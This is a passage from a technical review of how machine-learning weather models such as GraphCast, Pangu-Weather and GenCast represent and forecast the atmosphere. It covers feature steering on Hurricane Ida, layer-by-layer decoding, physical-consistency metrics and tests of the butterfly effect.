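A dictionary feature can also get a label by chance, because weather comes in large connected patches and a feature that is active in one patch will often overlap some unusual wind or humidity. Gu and Last measured how often this happens. They compared the layer-8 dictionary features of MacMillan and Ouellette with four quantities: vorticity, humidity, rising air and the change of wind with height. They also slid each activation pattern around the globe to 127 other longitudes, which kept its size, shape and latitude but broke any real link with the weather. A feature got a label only if its best match was clearly better than both the shifted matches and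 its match with the second-best quantity. When they ran the procedure on data with no real links, it still labelled 2.7% of the features, which would be about 110 in a dictionary of 4,096.

That error rate is tolerable for a survey of the whole dictionary, but a researcher looking for one striking example could easily pick one of the 110. A label that passes the test also has a narrow meaning. Gu and Last call a dictionary feature "ascent" if it is active where air is rising unusually fast, and they caution that its activation is not necessarily an estimate of how fast the air is rising.

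## How the network turns what it represents into a forecast

A network uses a representation if changing the representation changes the forecast in the way we would expect from its meaning. Suppose someone strengthens a dictionary feature that is active over cyclones. If the forecast stays the same, the later layers don't use the feature. If the forecast changes but the cyclones in it do not, the later layers use the feature for something other than forecasting cyclones.

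MacMillan and Ouellette found a cyclone feature in GraphCast, number 3243, that is a good test case. It might mark only rotation above some threshold, in which case GraphCast would have no separate representation of a cyclone. A feature that represents cyclones should affect the whole storm, including its winds, central pressure and decay over land.

### Turning a hurricane up and down

MacMillan and Ouellette tried this on Hurricane Ida. They started GraphCast from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, when Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly into a Category 4 storm. In each six-hour step, they ran the network up to layer 8, changed the hidden state there, and then ran the rest of the network.

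A sparse autoencoder reproduces a hidden state only approximately, so putting its reconstruction in place of the original would introduce errors of its own. MacMillan and Ouellette avoided this by splitting the hidden state $h$ into the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the leftover error:

$$h = \hat{h} + (h - \hat{h})$$

They multiplied the activation of feature 3243 by $1+\gamma$, recalculated the reconstruction and added the old error back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

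$$h' = h + \gamma\, z_f\, d_f$$

where $z_f$ is the activation of the dictionary feature and $d_f$ its direction. Suppose a hidden state of only two numbers is (3.1, 3.9), and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4). With $\gamma = 0.1$ the activation rises from 5 to 5.5 and the reconstruction becomes (3.3, 4.4). Adding the error of (0.1, −0.1) gives (3.4, 4.3). At mesh nodes where the feature is inactive, $z_f$ is zero and nothing changes.

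MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the change at each of the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast, using $\gamma$ values of −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. For each forecast they recorded the strongest wind at 10 metres, the lowest sea-level pressure and Ida's track. Higher values of $\gamma$ consistently gave stronger winds and lower pressure. With every value except 0.5, Ida kept roughly to its path and died out over land. At 0.5 it grew unphysically strong. They say that the other tropical cyclones they tried responded similarly.

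The runaway probably happens because GraphCast takes its own forecast as input. A stronger storm should activate the feature more strongly at the next step, and the factor $1+\gamma$ then multiplies an activation that is already higher. The real Ida reached Louisiana about 29 hours, or roughly five steps, after the start of these forecasts. If each increase carried over in full, five steps would multiply the activation by 1.6 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and by 7.6 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

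The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast depends on this direction in its hidden state, and that the storm changes in the expected way. It is less helpful for determining whether the feature represents tropical cyclones or only rotation. Air that spins faster needs lower pressure at the centre to keep it moving in a circle, so a feature for rotation could well produce the same stronger winds and deeper low. A better test would be to amplify feature 3243 in a rotating storm that is not tropical, such as a winter storm over the North Atlantic, but MacMillan and Ouellette report results only for tropical cyclones.

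### Wind and pressure in the altered storm

GraphCast outputs wind and geopotential separately, so a crude intervention might have produced stronger winds without the corresponding pressure field. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore checked the altered forecasts against known physical relations.

One was hydrostatic balance, where a small mismatch is no cause for alarm. ERA5 itself can be off by about 0.1 K at 500 hPa, and the balance ignores vertical acceleration, which can matter near a hurricane. They also checked mass continuity, which in ERA5's pressure coordinates reads

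$$\nabla_h\cdot \mathbf{v}_h + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_h$ is the horizontal wind and $\omega$ is the vertical motion, measured as a change in pressure. Where winds flow together, the air has to move up or down. Both relations largely held as the altered storms developed.

These relations apply nearly everywhere in the atmosphere, so they say little about cyclones in particular. Gradient-wind balance is more specific. It extends geostrophic balance to air that moves in a tight circle, which needs an extra force towards the centre:

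$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the wind speed around the eye and $f$ the same rotation term as in geostrophic balance. For a wind of 40 metres per second, 100 km from the eye of a storm at 28 degrees north, $v^2/r$ is 0.016 and $fv$ is 0.0027, so the pressure surface has to rise by about 1.9 metres for every kilometre outwards. A 10% stronger wind would need a 19% steeper slope, so an intervention that raised both by the same percentage would break the balance.

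MacMillan and Ouellette used the formula to calculate the wind from GraphCast's pressure forecast and compared the result with its wind forecast. For intermediate values of $\gamma$ the two matched closely, so wind and pressure had changed together in about the proportion that a real storm requires.

### Repair by later layers

MacMillan and Ouellette themselves suggest another possible explanation for the match. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed single layers from language models and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. GraphCast may do something similar. Eight processing steps and the decoder follow the altered layer, and the forecast then passes through the whole network up to 39 more times. GraphCast has trained almost entirely on storms whose wind and pressure are balanced. If its later steps make any disturbed state more like those storms, the forecast would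 be balanced even if the added direction had contained only a drop in pressure.

GraphCast would have learned something about cyclones in either case, but in different parts of the network. If the dictionary feature produces the match, that one direction represents wind and pressure in the right proportion. If the later layers produce it through repair, they contain the relation between wind and pressure, and the feature does little more than set the storm's strength. One test would be to add random directions of the same size at the same nodes. If those forecasts were also balanced, the balance would not be evidence about the cyclone feature. MacMillan and Ouellette report no such comparison.

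### Convection and rotation in seven storms

Gu and Last repeated the experiment with controls on seven rapidly intensifying cyclones, including Ida, and two other features from the same dictionary. They had labelled number 2401 as convection and number 3316 as low-level vorticity. Their formula changes only the part of an activation $z$ that exceeds its usual level $z_0$ at the same place and time of year without a storm:

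$$z' = z + (\alpha-1)\,\max(z-z_0,\,0)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the excess, and setting $\alpha = 3$ triples it. The change was applied within 1,500 km of each storm's starting position at every step of a four-day forecast.

Removing the excess made the forecast storms deepen less, by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. For control features that are active about equally often around the globe, the median was below 0.1 hPa. This control is weaker than it looks because, inside the storms, the control features reach only about 2% of the level of the convection features, so removing their excess would barely change the hidden state whatever they represent. Random directions of matched size would be a fairer comparison, but Gu and Last ran these only for a group of three convection features, not for the single features.

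They also amplified the features. GraphCast usually makes rapidly intensifying cyclones too weak, so a stronger storm should come closer to ERA5. With the best $\alpha$ for each storm, picked after seeing the results, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity. A forecaster cannot pick $\alpha$ that way, so Gu and Last also chose it for each storm from the other six:

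| Forecast | Median error in central pressure |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, unmodified | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Unmodified, plus the average correction from the other six storms | 2.3 hPa |

The convection feature lost its advantage because the storms needed very different amounts of it. Tripling the excess cut the error for Hurricane Michael from 6.4 to 1.6 hPa but raised it for Typhoon Haishen from 4.9 to 16.1 hPa. Vorticity kept its advantage, but a simple statistical correction of the reported pressure did slightly better without changing the network. Lower errors are also weak evidence of what a feature represents, because when the forecast storms are too weak, anything that deepens them will reduce the error until it overshoots.

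A feature labelled only as rotation also strengthens cyclones, so the Ida experiment would have looked much the same if feature 3243 had represented rotation.

Gu and Last also doubled either three convection features or three vorticity features during a forecast of Ida and watched the cyclone feature, 3243. After 48 hours its total activation around the storm had risen from about 115 to 163 with convection and to 190 with vorticity. It would have been 213 with ERA5 as the input at every step. All these features belong to layer 8, so none of them can influence another within one run of the network. The influence has to go through the forecast weather, where the storm gets stronger and the next step starts from that stronger storm.

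Some features affect the forecast without having any meteorological meaning. Gu and Last took one of the features that stay fixed to GraphCast's mesh and set it to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020. The global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface rose by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature of similar extent that stays fixed over land made almost no difference. The forecast depends on the mesh feature, but without a meteorological meaning for it, nobody can predict how removing it should change the forecast. Gu and Last suggest that such features may carry information from one region to another, though in a preliminary test, removing one of them barely altered the effects of amplifying the vorticity feature. Later layers may also rely on a feature that is always active at the same nodes as if it were a constant, so that setting it to zero produces hidden states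 unlike any in training. Replacing it with its average value would be a less disruptive test.

Cheon's experiment on the small transformer SONNY is the only comparable one on another weather model. Changing a single dictionary feature shifted temperature forecasts by up to 3 K in either direction, mostly where that feature is normally active. Temperature is the natural output to check for a heatwave feature, but wind and pressure would have been more informative for the typhoon feature.

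All these interventions use directions from one trained dictionary. Liu and colleagues found that cyclone information is spread over several dictionary features, which differ between training runs, so GraphCast probably doesn't rely on feature 3243 alone to handle a cyclone. Nobody has reported repeating the Ida experiment with a second dictionary.

### Decoding a forecast from every layer

Beylich and colleagues use a method called intermediate decoding, which turns the hidden state after each processing step into a weather map, to show how the forecast develops inside the network. Unlike an intervention, this method starts from the forecast and doesn't require a candidate feature to change.

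The obvious method, skipping the remaining steps and passing the hidden state straight to the decoder, produces maps with impossibly large values and traces of the network's own grid. One reason is that every step adds to the hidden state, so its average at an earlier step differs from the average the decoder was trained on. The other is that different layers may store the same quantity differently. If layer 4 stored humidity in the first of two numbers and the decoder read humidity from the second, the decoded humidity would be wrong even though layer 4 held the correct value.

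Beylich and colleagues correct both problems with a translator, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues developed for language models in 2023. It is an affine transformation, which means that it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant:

$$\tilde{h}_{\text{final}} = W_k h_k + b_k$$

The matrix $W_k$ can swap, mix and rescale the numbers, and $b_k$ corrects the drift. For GraphCast, $W_k$ is 512 by 512, and each layer has one translator that applies everywhere on the globe. To train the translators, Beylich and colleagues ran 1,462 six-hour forecasts for 2020 and saved the hidden states. They then adjusted $W_k$ and $b_k$ to bring the translated state as close as possible to the same forecast's state after the last step. They trained on 1,170 of the forecasts, validated on the rest, and left GraphCast itself unchanged.

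They did the same for Microsoft's Aurora and for ArchesWeather, a transformer that forecasts one day at a time on a coarse 1.5-degree grid and took about a hundredth of the computing to train. Both models change resolution internally, which complicates the method. States from Aurora's coarsest layers must pass through three translators, with the network's own steps back to finer resolution in between.

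The decoded maps from one run are all forecasts for the same moment. GraphCast's fourth step gives a rougher version of the same six-hour forecast as its twelfth, whereas the fourth time step in a physics-based model would correspond to an earlier time than the twelfth.

### A first forecast before any processing

Across 48 forecasts, every processing step in all three networks reduced the overall error, except one step in Aurora that increased it slightly. Surprisingly, a useful forecast existed before the first step.

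Beylich and colleagues decoded the encoder's output directly, before any processing step, and compared the result with a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest input. For most variables, the mean squared error of the decoded output was 30 to 70% of the no-change forecast's error in GraphCast, 50 to 85% in Aurora and 60 to 80% in ArchesWeather. No single processing step reduced the error as much as the encoder and decoder did.

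They also took the change from the latest input that this early forecast predicts and correlated its map with the change that the full network predicts:

| Variable | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Temperature at 2 metres | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.82 means the early map accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the full one, and 0.61 means a little over a third. The early maps already show the large waves of the mid-latitude atmosphere, shifted downstream from their earlier positions.

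At this stage the mesh nodes have not exchanged messages, so each one has only local information. But the input covers two times, which is enough to show which way a nearby pattern is moving, and the encoder and decoder both use data from the immediate surroundings. The networks also receive the position, the time of day and the season. Together, this information is apparently enough to move a wave along or continue the daily cycle of temperature. GraphCast also receives the incoming sunlight, which may explain its 0.94 for temperature.

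Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting, in addition to converting the weather into hidden numbers and back. That seems right, but the figures also include any predictive skill the translator adds. Because it was trained to match the finished hidden state, it could learn which local patterns tend to go with which changes. A probe that is too powerful raises the same problem, though using a single affine formula for the whole globe limits how much the translator can add. A translator trained to go from the raw weather input to the finished state would give a baseline, but the study does not report one.

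### From large scales to small

The processing steps then correct the forecast from large scales to small. In one GraphCast forecast over Europe and the North Atlantic, the first steps changed the height of the 500 hPa surface by up to about 30 metres in broad, smooth patches. The last steps changed it by about 4 metres, in much finer detail. Beylich and colleagues summarised the scale by an average wavenumber, roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe. Between the early forecast and the last step, this number rose from 13 to 71 in GraphCast, from 27 to 107 in Aurora and from 12 to 25 in ArchesWeather. For GraphCast, features shrank from about 1,500 km across to less than 300 km. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, the progression occurs partly within each stage, and Aurora jumps back to larger scales when it enters its coarsest stage.

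The variables also settle in a similar order. Sea-level pressure and the height of the 500 hPa surface are good from the start and improve quickly, while humidity improves most towards the end.

Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, offer a theory that would explain the change of scale. They treat the hidden state at each mesh node as the position of a particle in a space with as many dimensions as the state has numbers. They suggest that the processing steps move these particles downhill on a learned landscape, a kind of free energy, towards its lowest point. In the notation for GraphCast's steps, the update would follow the steepest slope of an energy $E$:

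$$F_k(h) \propto -\nabla E(h)$$

The networks would then be solving physical equations, though not the ones that meteorologists use. The order of the scales fits this theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so a network trained to reduce squared error reduces its error most by getting those right first, as Beylich and colleagues note. The two studies also share all four authors, so their agreement on the order of scales is not independent confirmation. A stricter test is possible for the simplest version of the theory. If the updates follow the slope of a single energy, any two hidden numbers must have equal effects on each other's updates.

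### When the winds come into balance

Beylich and colleagues also measured geostrophic balance in the decoded forecasts at 500 hPa. They divided the average size of the ageostrophic wind, the part that departs from the balance, by the average size of the geostrophic wind. For features larger than about 1,000 km, this ratio was 0.2 or less from the earliest layers of GraphCast and Aurora onward. In ArchesWeather, it started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the last stage. For smaller features, the ratio fell by about 30% through the networks and ended close to the value in ERA5.

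The early balance at large scales has been taken as a sign that balance is intrinsic to the forecast and does not come from a late correction. A simpler explanation for GraphCast and ArchesWeather is that both add their predicted change to the latest input, which comes from ERA5 and is already balanced. If that change is small, the sum stays nearly balanced even when the change itself is poorly balanced. Aurora predicts the whole state directly, so its early balance is better evidence that balance is intrinsic. Applying the test to the predicted changes alone would show whether the same is true of the other two.

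In ordinary forecasts, GraphCast seems to bring small-scale wind and pressure into balance late in its processing, which makes the repair explanation for Hurricane Ida more plausible. Much of a hurricane's structure is smaller than 1,000 km, and MacMillan and Ouellette altered the hidden state at layer 8, which left half of the processing steps to balance wind and pressure. The comparison is loose, because the ratio covers the whole globe outside the tropics and geostrophic balance describes a hurricane's core poorly.

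### What a full account would need

The Ida experiment links one direction at layer 8 to the strength of the storm, and intermediate decoding shows the order in which parts of the forecast appear. Neither method explains the calculations inside the updates $F_k$, so neither gives a full account of the steps from input to forecast. Beylich and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not connect the changing forecast to the network's learned parameters.

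Tempest and colleagues give an example of such an account from image recognition, where researchers have traced how a network recognises a dog's head by first detecting eyes, snout, fur and tongue. For Ida, the account would describe which input fields activate feature 3243, which later steps depend on it, and how those steps change wind and pressure. MacMillan and Ouellette consider steering a single feature a precondition for this work.

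Both methods also examine only the numbers at GraphCast's mesh nodes, not those on its 327,660 mesh edges. This doesn't affect decoding a map, because the decoder does not use the mesh edges, but it matters for explaining how distant weather influences a storm. Translators can follow a quantity from layer to layer only if an affine formula connects its forms in those layers. The agreement that Beylich and colleagues measured between layers could also miss a feature that varies little but matters for the forecast.

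Combining the two methods could test whether later layers repair a mismatch between wind and pressure. A researcher could alter Ida at layer 8 and then decode the storm after every later step. If wind and pressure matched immediately, the dictionary feature would probably contain both. If they started out mismatched and converged step by step, the later layers would be repairing the mismatch. However, the translators were trained on undisturbed forecasts, so they might hide some of the mismatch.

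## Whether the model responds as the atmosphere does

When MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened Hurricane Ida inside GraphCast, the storm's wind and pressure stayed in balance. But a model could keep that balance on every forecast map and still move a storm too fast, or let it grow when a real storm would decay.

A model is physically consistent to the extent that its output agrees with known physical relations, such as a balance of forces or conservation of mass. It has dynamical fidelity to the extent that its states develop over time in agreement with the processes of the real system. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* that a physically consistent model can still lack dynamical fidelity.

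### A weight on a spring

Suppose the real system follows the rule $\dot{x} = F(x)$, where $F$ gives the rate of change in every state $x$. Lassen and colleagues write each known physical relation as a quantity $Q_j$ that is zero when a rule satisfies it. If $J$ is the list of relations that researchers can test, the rules that pass every test form the set

$$\mathfrak{F}_J=\{\tilde F : Q_j[\tilde F]=0 \ \text{ for every } j\in J\}$$

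The true rule $F$ belongs to this set, but many other rules may too. A further test can only remove rules from the set, and those that remain may not resemble $F$. A complete list of relations would leave only $F$, but nobody has one that can be tested for the atmosphere.

They illustrate this with an oscillator, for example a weight on a spring with position $q$ and velocity $p$:

$$\dot q = p, \qquad \dot p = -q, \qquad H = \tfrac12\,(q^2+p^2)$$

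On a plot of velocity against position, the state travels around a circle, and the energy $H$ stays constant. A model that makes both rates of change 10% too large travels around the same circle 10% too fast. It conserves energy, so it passes a test of energy conservation however long it runs. But after five real swings it has made five and a half, and the weight is at the wrong end of its swing. A model with a little friction can instead keep exactly the right period while losing nearly half its energy in each swing.

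The fast model would fail a stricter consistency test, because its weight moves further in each time step than its velocity allows. Lassen and colleagues call this kind of check a budget. Budgets also miss some errors, because a model that moves air too fast in the first half of a step and too slowly in the second can still balance its budget over the whole step.

### Balance and conservation in ten-day forecasts

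In 2024, Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF found that machine learning weather models struggled to reproduce the geostrophic relation between wind and pressure and had too little energy in small-scale winds. He thought part of Pangu-Weather's lead in accuracy came from such faults.

Researchers then used different checks for different models, which made the results hard to compare. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) puts nine measures into one framework. Three cover the conservation of dry air, water and energy, three cover how wind energy divides among large and small scales, and three cover the relations between wind, temperature and pressure. The paper applies them to ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. The models include FuXi, another purely learned model, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller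 processes.

| Measure at day 10 | IFS | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in dry air (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | not tested | −0.0001 |
| Drift in water relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | not tested | +0.02 |
| Wavelength below which less than half the wind energy remains (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 | 315 |
| Geostrophic imbalance above ERA5's (m/s) | 0.17 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 28.79 | −0.50 |
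| Hydrostatic imbalance above ERA5's (m²/s²) | −1.67 | −12.26 | −19.45 | −33.63 | −11.92 |

The drift in dry air is tiny for a weather forecast. GraphCast's loss would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa in ten days. At that rate, the drop would reach about 11 hPa in a year, too much for any climate simulation. NeuralGCM's near-perfect figure is less impressive than it seems, because Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated its dry air from ERA5's surface pressure.

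Negative values in the last row mean that the forecasts are closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5, but this isn't an improvement. ERA5's imbalance comes mostly from interpolation between levels and from combining observations with a model, and Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the lower values in the learned forecasts to smoothing. They compare each imbalance with ERA5's instead of with zero because a model that blurred the weather completely would do very well on a test that measured only balance.

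Small-scale noise could produce much of FuXi's figure of 28.79 metres per second, which looks like a complete breakdown of geostrophic balance. At 45 degrees of latitude, an error of one metre in the height of a pressure surface between two grid points 28 km apart changes the calculated geostrophic wind by about 3.4 metres per second, so noise of a few metres would be enough. Kasteleyn and colleagues found excess small-scale energy in FuXi and suspect noise at the grid scale. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep learning weather prediction model* similarly found that noise in the output of Bris, a high-resolution model, produced unrealistic gradients and upset several balances during windstorm Poly.

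The choice of reference data can also change the ranking. Compared against ERA5, Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM seemed to reproduce the fall of temperature with height better than the IFS did. When Kasteleyn and colleagues instead used ECMWF's operational analysis, from which the IFS forecasts start, the IFS did best.

Global averages can hide local faults. According to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, AI-generated hurricanes often looked convincing but departed noticeably from gradient-wind balance near their centres. Both models studied also tended to make the storms' inner cores too large.

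### What weakens the polar vortex

A test of whether a model reproduces the atmosphere's dynamics has to follow a process over time. Lassen and colleagues chose the winter polar vortex, a ring of westerly winds high above the Arctic. Very large waves rising from the lower atmosphere can slow or even reverse these winds. The Northern Annular Mode (NAM) is an index of the vortex's strength, positive when the vortex is strong and negative when it is weak or disrupted.

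Researchers took 772 dates from 46 winters of ERA5 on which the Northern Annular Mode (NAM) was close to zero, and looked for earlier conditions that separated the dates after which it strengthened from those after which it weakened. Experts chose the quantities to search, such as the average westerly wind and the upward movement of wave activity. Combining these quantities with different regions, heights and periods of up to 30 days gave 7,875 candidate predictors. For each one, a program found the threshold that best separated the NAM's later paths.

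Many of these splits would arise by chance. The program therefore kept a split only if it pointed the same way in at least 95% of 1,000 tests on winters left out of the fitting, and if it explained more than splits found in shuffled data. This left 283 splits. A second search within the resulting groups gave 672 combinations of two conditions, each of which picked out a set of dates. Lassen and colleagues then held these sets fixed and checked whether weather models started on the same dates gave the NAM the same average and spread as in ERA5.

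| Average error over days 6–10 | GraphCast | FengWu | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NAM, all 672 sets | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average NAM, strong shifts to negative values | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Average NAM, weak shifts to negative values | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Global temperature (K), all 672 sets | 2.29 | 1.76 | 2.17 |

FengWu, another learned weather model, had the lowest errors in temperature and wind at every lead time. It also followed the NAM best for the first three days, but Pangu-Weather was best from day 4, and by day 10 FengWu was the worst of the three models.

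The results show that a general accuracy score is a poor guide to how well a model forecasts the vortex, but they are weaker evidence that the models have learned the wrong dynamics. The temperature score covers the whole globe at 13 levels, while the NAM describes only the northern stratosphere, so the ranking could change just because FengWu is relatively poor there. A steady bias in the forecast NAM would also count as an error on every set of dates, even if the model responded correctly to the waves. The 672 sets also overlap, since they all come from the same 772 dates.

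Lassen and colleagues add that the relations they found are predictive and need not be causal. Some predictors summarise up to 30 days of weather that the models never receive, so an error may come from missing information. The study also doesn't measure the physical consistency of the three models, so only the mathematics and the oscillator support its claim that consistency is not enough. The NAM results show only that forecast accuracy is not enough.

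### Pangu-Weather as a laboratory

Meteorologists have long tested their understanding by disturbing a simplified atmosphere and watching what happens. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They expected a small local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents it, but in the real atmosphere the speed of winds and waves limits how fast a disturbance can spread.

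Their starting point was the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, Pangu-Weather would gradually change this average state, so they subtracted the change at every step:

$$x_{t+1}=N(x_t)-\big(N(\bar x)-\bar x\big)+f$$

Here $N$ is Pangu-Weather, $\bar x$ is the average atmosphere, and $f$ is an optional forcing, such as extra heating. If $x_t=\bar x$ and $f=0$, the state never changes, so any change must come from the disturbance.

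In the first experiment, they warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 K a day. Theory predicts winds converging along the equator, a pair of cyclonic gyres on either side of it, and a chain of highs and lows spreading towards the poles. The model produced all of these, and the chain was stronger in the northern winter hemisphere, as expected. By day 20 the height of the 500 hPa surface had changed by more than 100 metres in places, which seems a lot for heating that had added at most 2 K. The waves may also have drawn energy from the jet stream. Checking whether the size was right would require the same experiment in a physics-based model.

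They then placed a trough of low pressure over the western end of the North Pacific storm track. Such a trough should set off a surface storm to its east, followed by more storms as the disturbance spreads downstream. A surface storm appeared within two days, and by day 4 it lay almost directly under the trough, as in a mature storm. Small, warm-cored storms resembling the polar lows of the winter Pacific developed behind it. In a summer atmosphere, the same experiment produced much weaker storms and no polar lows.

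The hardest test was an isolated hollow, 100 metres deep, in the height of the 500 hPa surface, with no matching wind or temperature. Air should first rush towards the hollow and then turn under the influence of the Earth's rotation until it flows around it. Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and Hakim and Masanam used the three shortest:

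| Time | Wind | Depth of the hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 100 m |
| 1 hour | about 5 m/s, towards the hollow | 89 m |
| 3 hours | up to about 10 m/s, turning clockwise | 74 m |
| 6 hours | nearly parallel to the height contours | 58 m |

At this latitude, a pendulum's plane of swing takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn, so the timing is roughly right. On the equator, where the Earth's rotation has no horizontal turning effect, the wind blew straight into the hollow. The snapshots of balanced weather that the model learned from include no deep hollow without wind, so it is unlikely to have simply matched past cases.

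Finally, Hakim and Masanam added low-pressure systems of different strengths to the summer tropical Atlantic in Pangu-Weather. Real hurricanes need moist air and a strong enough initial disturbance. In the model, systems weaker than about 5 hPa did not develop, while stronger ones intensified rapidly and took more northerly tracks. When the researchers removed all water vapour, a strong system decayed.

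The researchers judged all four results against published theory and observations, mostly by eye, and did not run a physics-based model for comparison. The results are still better evidence that the model has captured atmospheric dynamics than a score on later years of ERA5, because they show how it responds to deliberate changes. They are strong evidence against the view that Pangu-Weather only interpolates between past weather maps, but they do not establish whether its responses are the right size.

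### The sensitivities of cyclone Xynthia

Sensitivities are easier to compare with those of a physics-based model, because weather services have calculated them for decades. They use an adjoint, a companion to the forecast model that works backwards from a chosen result to estimate how much each small change in the starting state would have affected it. For a neural network, the gradient from one backward pass gives the same kind of estimate.

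In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Doyle and colleagues (2025) studied Xynthia, a destructive cyclone that struck western Europe in February 2010. They calculated the gradients of a 36-hour forecast by FourCastNet version 2, a learned model from Nvidia, and compared them with sensitivities from the adjoint of a physics-based model. If the network had learned how such a storm develops, its forecast should depend on the same parts of the earlier atmosphere as the physics-based model's forecast does.

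The two sets of maps had very similar structures. The researchers also changed the starting state according to the sensitivities and reran the forecasts, and the changes affected the storm similarly in both models. This second step makes the result more convincing than the maps alone would.

The agreement covers one storm, one network and a short forecast, so it doesn't show how learned models in general behave. The adjoint is also an imperfect standard, because it assumes that small changes grow in proportion to their size, while the network's gradient follows its full nonlinear calculation.

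### How small errors grow

Learned models have failed most clearly at reproducing how very small errors grow. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance first grows in thunderstorms, then spreads through waves to larger and larger weather systems. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, the disturbance reaches the largest scales after about two weeks, which sets a limit on forecasting that better measurements cannot remove.

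Suppose instead that all errors doubled every two days, whatever their size. An initial error about a thousand times smaller would need ten extra doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast would stay useful for 20 more days. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20, and so on without limit. In the real atmosphere, smaller weather systems develop faster. If an error took 5 days to spread from one scale to the next larger one, 2.5 days at the scale below and 1.25 at the scale below that, the total time would be

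$$5+2.5+1.25+\dots = 10 \text{ days}$$

However small the initial error, the forecast would fail after ten days. The test for a model is therefore whether smaller errors grow faster.

Researchers run an ensemble of forecasts and measure how far the winds spread apart. The usual measure is the difference kinetic energy, the variance of the eastward wind $u$ across the forecasts plus that of the northward wind $v$:

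$$\text{DKE} = \operatorname{var}(u)+\operatorname{var}(v)$$

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reported the first such test, on Pangu-Weather. Small initial differences grew only slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect. *AI Weather Models cannot simulate the "Butterfly Effect"* (Selz and Craig, 2025) extended the test to many more learned models and compared them with ICON, a German physics-based model run on grids of 2.5 and 20 km. Five forecasts were started on 26 June 2021 from states whose differences were only 0.1% of those in an ECMWF ensemble.

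*Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports the full results. No learned model reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors grew no faster than large ones. In others they did grow faster, but only because of numerical noise, the rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. A researcher who looked only at the growth curve could have mistaken this for the error growth that thunderstorms cause.

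### Ensembles and the movement of energy

Newer models such as GenCast produce many possible forecasts from one starting state by adding random numbers inside the network. Their developers train them to give a realistic spread. A 2026 study by Kim and colleagues suggests that GenCast's spread grows too slowly at the largest and smallest scales, although this training might be expected to help it handle error growth better.

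*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 five-day forecasts from each of GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS ensemble, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, with the physics-based IFS ensemble as the standard. The spread of the learned ensembles grew realistically at scales of about 4,000 km and above, but the paper concludes that the models fail to reproduce the rapid initial growth of small errors.

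The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. At a scale of about 400 km, GenCast, AIFS and FourCastNet 3 had as much spread as the IFS from their first output, and the IFS spread was already at its maximum. Spread that starts at its maximum can't grow, so the experiment did not test these three models at that scale. Only NeuralGCM started with less, under a tenth of the IFS spread, and its spread did not grow as it should have.

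Chen and colleagues also looked at how the kinetic energy of the winds changed at each scale. In theory, energy should show a net movement from small weather systems to larger ones. By four and a half days, small scales had lost energy in the IFS, as expected, and had lost less in NeuralGCM. They showed no steady loss in FourCastNet 3, and they gained energy in GenCast and AIFS. Yet these last three models had more realistic amounts of small-scale energy than NeuralGCM, so a snapshot of their winds would have looked better even though the change over time was less realistic.

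The change in energy is only indirect evidence of movement between scales. At each scale $n$, it is the sum of several processes:

$$\frac{\partial E_n}{\partial t}=T_n+S_n-D_n$$

$T_n$ is the energy that arrives from other scales, $S_n$ the energy from sources such as heating, and $D_n$ the loss through friction or the model's own smoothing. NeuralGCM filters out small-scale motion to keep its solver stable, so its energy losses may come partly from $D_n$ rather than from a realistic transfer. The energy gains in GenCast and AIFS probably also have a simpler cause. Both models add random noise that is independent from point to point, which puts energy into the smallest scales, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They analysed only one start date, chosen for its strong storms over North America.

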